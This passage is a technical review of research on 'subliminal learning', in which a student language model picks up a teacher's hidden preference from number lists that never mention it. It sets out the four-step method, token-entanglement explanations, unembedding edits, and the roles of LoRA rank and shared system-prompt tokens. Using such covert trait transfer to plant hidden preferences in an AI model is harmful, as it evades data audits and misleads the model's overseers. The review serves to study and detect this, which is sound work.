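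This can reverse the side effect. Suppose M has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). Training for *No* over *Never* then moves h in the direction (−1, −3) instead of (1, −1):

| Movement of h | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), free hidden state | −1.00 | −3.00 | +3.00 |
| (−1, −3), shared weights | +1.40 | −0.60 | −2.60 |

The gap between *No* and *Never* widens by the same amount in both rows, but in the second row the preferred answer gains and the opposite answer loses. Updates would follow the causal inner product if M resembled Cov(γ)⁻¹, but neither paper gives a reason to expect this.

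The single-prompt experiments suggest that the assumption fails after the first few steps. Suppose h moves in a fixed direction v while the unembeddings stay fixed. Probability keeps shifting to tokens that extend further along v, so the weighted average ⟨W̄, v⟩ can only rise. A token below this average stays below it, so its probability can't recover once it starts to fall.

But in Llama-3-8B without supervised training, *Sure* recovered after " certain" had replaced it. Updates to the unembeddings could in principle have caused this, but they were probably too small at the learning rate of 0.0000001. More likely, the hidden state changed direction during training, whereas in the simplified model it keeps moving in nearly the same direction.

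Razin and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the CHES score, which they derived from it, identified the most harmful training pairs. But the score leaves out the unembeddings, so its success is little evidence that they predict which tokens gain probability.

### Subliminal learning and entangled tokens

Subliminal learning offers a test outside preference training. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference from another model's outputs even if those outputs never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the experiment as follows:

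1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls. The instruction is in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, which leaves 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on these lists without the instruction.
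4. They ask the student for its favorite animal. In successful runs, it names the teacher's animal more often than before.

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the cause is token entanglement, where raising one token's probability also raises another's. The instruction to love owls moves the teacher's hidden states towards W_owl. If the unembedding of *087* points in a similar direction, *087* also becomes more likely, so the teacher writes it more often. Training the student on *087* then moves its hidden states towards W_087, which makes *owl* more likely. The effect works in both directions because a dot product is symmetric. Zur and colleagues attributed the entanglement to the softmax bottleneck, in which tokens have to share directions when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

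The output layer can't explain the whole effect, because the student trains on number lists but is then asked about animals. If every text had its own freely adjustable hidden state, training on number lists wouldn't change the hidden state for the animal question. Updating the unembeddings could make *087* more likely as an answer, but not *owl*. Subliminal learning therefore requires the shared layers that the theorems leave out.

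### Editing the vector of one token

The best evidence for entanglement comes from a simpler experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). The teacher's trait is a high probability for one token, such as *seven* or *owl*. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities after sequences of random tokens, but the loss leaves out the preferred token. On unrelated prompts, the student's probability for the preferred token still rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia-410M, and reached 0.62 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

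When the preferred token was *seven*, the other tokens that gained most were number words such as *eight*, *nine* and *six*. Ordinary cosine similarity to *seven* partly predicted a token's gain in logit, with a rank correlation of 0.44 across the vocabulary. When Madl instead used the actual movement of the hidden state, a single direction explained 99.5% of the variation in the logit changes. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about where the hidden state moves, not how the output layer converts that movement into logits.

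Madl then edited the student's unembedding of the preferred token to remove the part it shared with its nearest neighbors. The token's probability fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001. Removing a random part with the same number of dimensions had no effect. The edited model predicted ordinary text as well as before and could still learn the preference from direct training. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same edit lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

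The edit also shortens the vector, which could make the token less competitive for reasons unrelated to its neighbors. Two further tests avoid this problem:

- Madl left the unembedding unchanged and dropped its nearest neighbors from the loss. The preferred token's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33 without the nearest 5, to 0.21 without the nearest 20, and to 0.03 without the nearest 100. Dropping random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49.
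- Because the loss didn't involve the preferred token, its unembedding had no influence on how the hidden states moved. Madl could therefore replace it with 27 other vectors after training. The closer a replacement was to the average of the neighbors, the more its logit had risen, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

The effect was just as strong when the output layer stayed frozen during training. These results show that raising a token's neighbors can also raise the token itself by changing only the hidden state.

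It is less clear whether this explains the original experiment. Madl also trained students on number lists from a teacher that preferred a certain digit, again leaving that digit out of the loss. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and the edit removed the effect. But the effect was small, and Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause of subliminal learning. The preferred token was also a number, and 36 of its 40 nearest neighbors were other number tokens, so its link to other numbers is much less surprising than a link between owls and *087*.

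Another difference is that Madl's effect doesn't depend on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Subliminal learning is most reliable when the two come from the same model, which suggests that it depends on more than similarities between tokens.

### From favorite numbers to favorite animals

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested the link between numbers and animals without training the model. Velmurugan told Llama 3.1 that it loved a certain number, then asked for its favorite animal. The test covered 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens, on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model.

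If the output layer explained the link, an animal should score higher for a number when their unembeddings are more similar. The cosine similarity between the two unembeddings correlated with the animals' scores at 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variance in either. Part of the correlation was not specific to the animal. Subtracting the average correlation obtained with other animals' vectors left 0.155 in the smaller model and 0.046 in the larger.

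Velmurugan also measured where in the network the number starts to determine the answer. The test uses two prompts with different numbers and copies the hidden state at the answer position from one run to the other, partway through the layers. If the final animal scores then follow the prompt that supplied the copy, the copied state determined the answer. On a scale where 0 means no influence and about 1 means full control, copying at half depth scored 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. With eight layers remaining in both models, the scores were 0.59 and 0.95, so the larger model's greater number of layers doesn't fully explain the difference.

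So in the larger model, the intermediate layers determine the answer earlier, while the fixed unembeddings predict it less well. The logits are still dot products between h and the unembeddings, but the number in the prompt affects h through many layers of computation. The similarity between the two tokens' unembeddings reflects little of that computation.

A small comparison with trained students supports the geometric account more. For 16 animals, Velmurugan compared the measurements with published results on how strongly students acquired each preference. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the measure based on output vectors and 0.11 for the one based on copying hidden states. The 0.56 correlation missed the study's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests, and the published results came from only one training run per animal. A measure based on steering vectors had a higher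 correlation, 0.77.

### Numbers made of several tokens

Llama 3.1 has a single token for every number of up to three digits. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so they have unembeddings for *0*, *8* and *7* but not for *087*. The score for a whole number in Qwen is therefore the sum of the log probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it.

Velmurugan did this for the 1,000 three-digit strings in two small Qwen3 models, and checked whether loving an animal made a model favor the same numbers that made it favor the animal. The average correlation between these two effects was 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 0.08 in the larger Llama 3.1 model, and about −0.05 in both Qwen models.

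A different scoring method would have hidden this. When Velmurugan combined numbers of one, two and three digits and averaged the log probabilities per digit, the correlations became positive, at 0.10 and 0.23. If three-digit numbers tend to score higher than one-digit numbers in both directions of the test, combining the groups produces a positive correlation even if the two directions are unrelated among numbers of the same length. After adjusting the scores for length, Velmurugan found correlations of −0.05 and −0.03.

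The simplest version of entanglement is hard to reconcile with two results. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B, which splits numbers into digits, but Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1, which has the single number tokens that the explanation needs. Animals could still be linked to individual digits or to whole sequences, but those links would have to involve the hidden states after each digit, not just a pair of fixed vectors.

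### Low-rank fine-tuning and shared prompt tokens

Nief and colleagues traced the effect to two details of the training procedure. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all the weights. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Cloud and colleagues used a rank of 8 for their open models.

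In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles and owls, and it never appeared for dolphins. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

The second detail is the system prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" prompts differ only in the model and company they name.

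| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | none | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The adapters changed only the attention and feedforward layers, so the unembeddings are the same in every cell. Yet the share of wolves ranges from under 1% to 98%, so any link between wolves and numbers in the output layer doesn't determine whether the preference transfers.

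Nief and colleagues then switched the adapters on only at certain positions in the text. For cats and eagles, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt produced most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little. When the system prompt was empty, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, and training without those tokens removed it.

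They also copied the adapters' effect on the early layers into a model without adapters. This worked at many prompt positions but not at the last one before the answer, so later attention layers have to process the signal. A direct push on the final hidden state, as in the simplest account of entanglement, would not need this step.

These results suggest that the student learns to add something to its internal state whenever it reads a familiar part of the prompt. This addition helps it imitate the teacher's numbers and also changes its answer about animals. Nief and colleagues still describe these two effects as entangled, but the entanglement they mean could be anywhere in the model's representations and parameters. They don't explain why matching the numbers should favor the right animal.

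Their title is too strong if it means that only LoRA can produce subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that training only the embedding matrix strengthened the effect, and even produced it in models that showed no sign of it with the usual method. Adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt did the same. Both findings are consistent with shared prompt tokens being important. If a model has a separate output matrix, training its input embeddings can affect its answer to the animal question only through tokens that appear in both that question's prompt and the training texts.

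### What the number lists reveal about the teacher

Hu and colleagues also showed that number lists can carry information about the teacher's animal without any special link between pairs of tokens. Suppose we keep the original model's weights fixed and look for the system prompt that makes the teacher's lists most likely. The average loss for a prompt s is

a constant + the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with the teacher's prompt and with s

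The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. So with enough data, no other prompt can fit the lists better than the teacher's own. This holds however the prompt influences the numbers, whether through similar unembeddings or through the layers before them.

Nobody can search all possible prompts, so Hu and colleagues trained 128 freely adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt. They then had the model put these vectors into words and kept the wordings that fitted the data best. On number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. On the cat data, one recovered prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

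The method also recovered the teacher's trait from some datasets that had no effect on students, so those numbers contained information that ordinary fine-tuning didn't turn into a preference. Schrodi et al. (described in both Nief et al. and Velmurugan) found that much of the signal is at a few positions where the teacher's instruction changes which number it predicts. Masking those positions during training removed the effect, so they argued that the effect doesn't require entanglement across the whole vocabulary.
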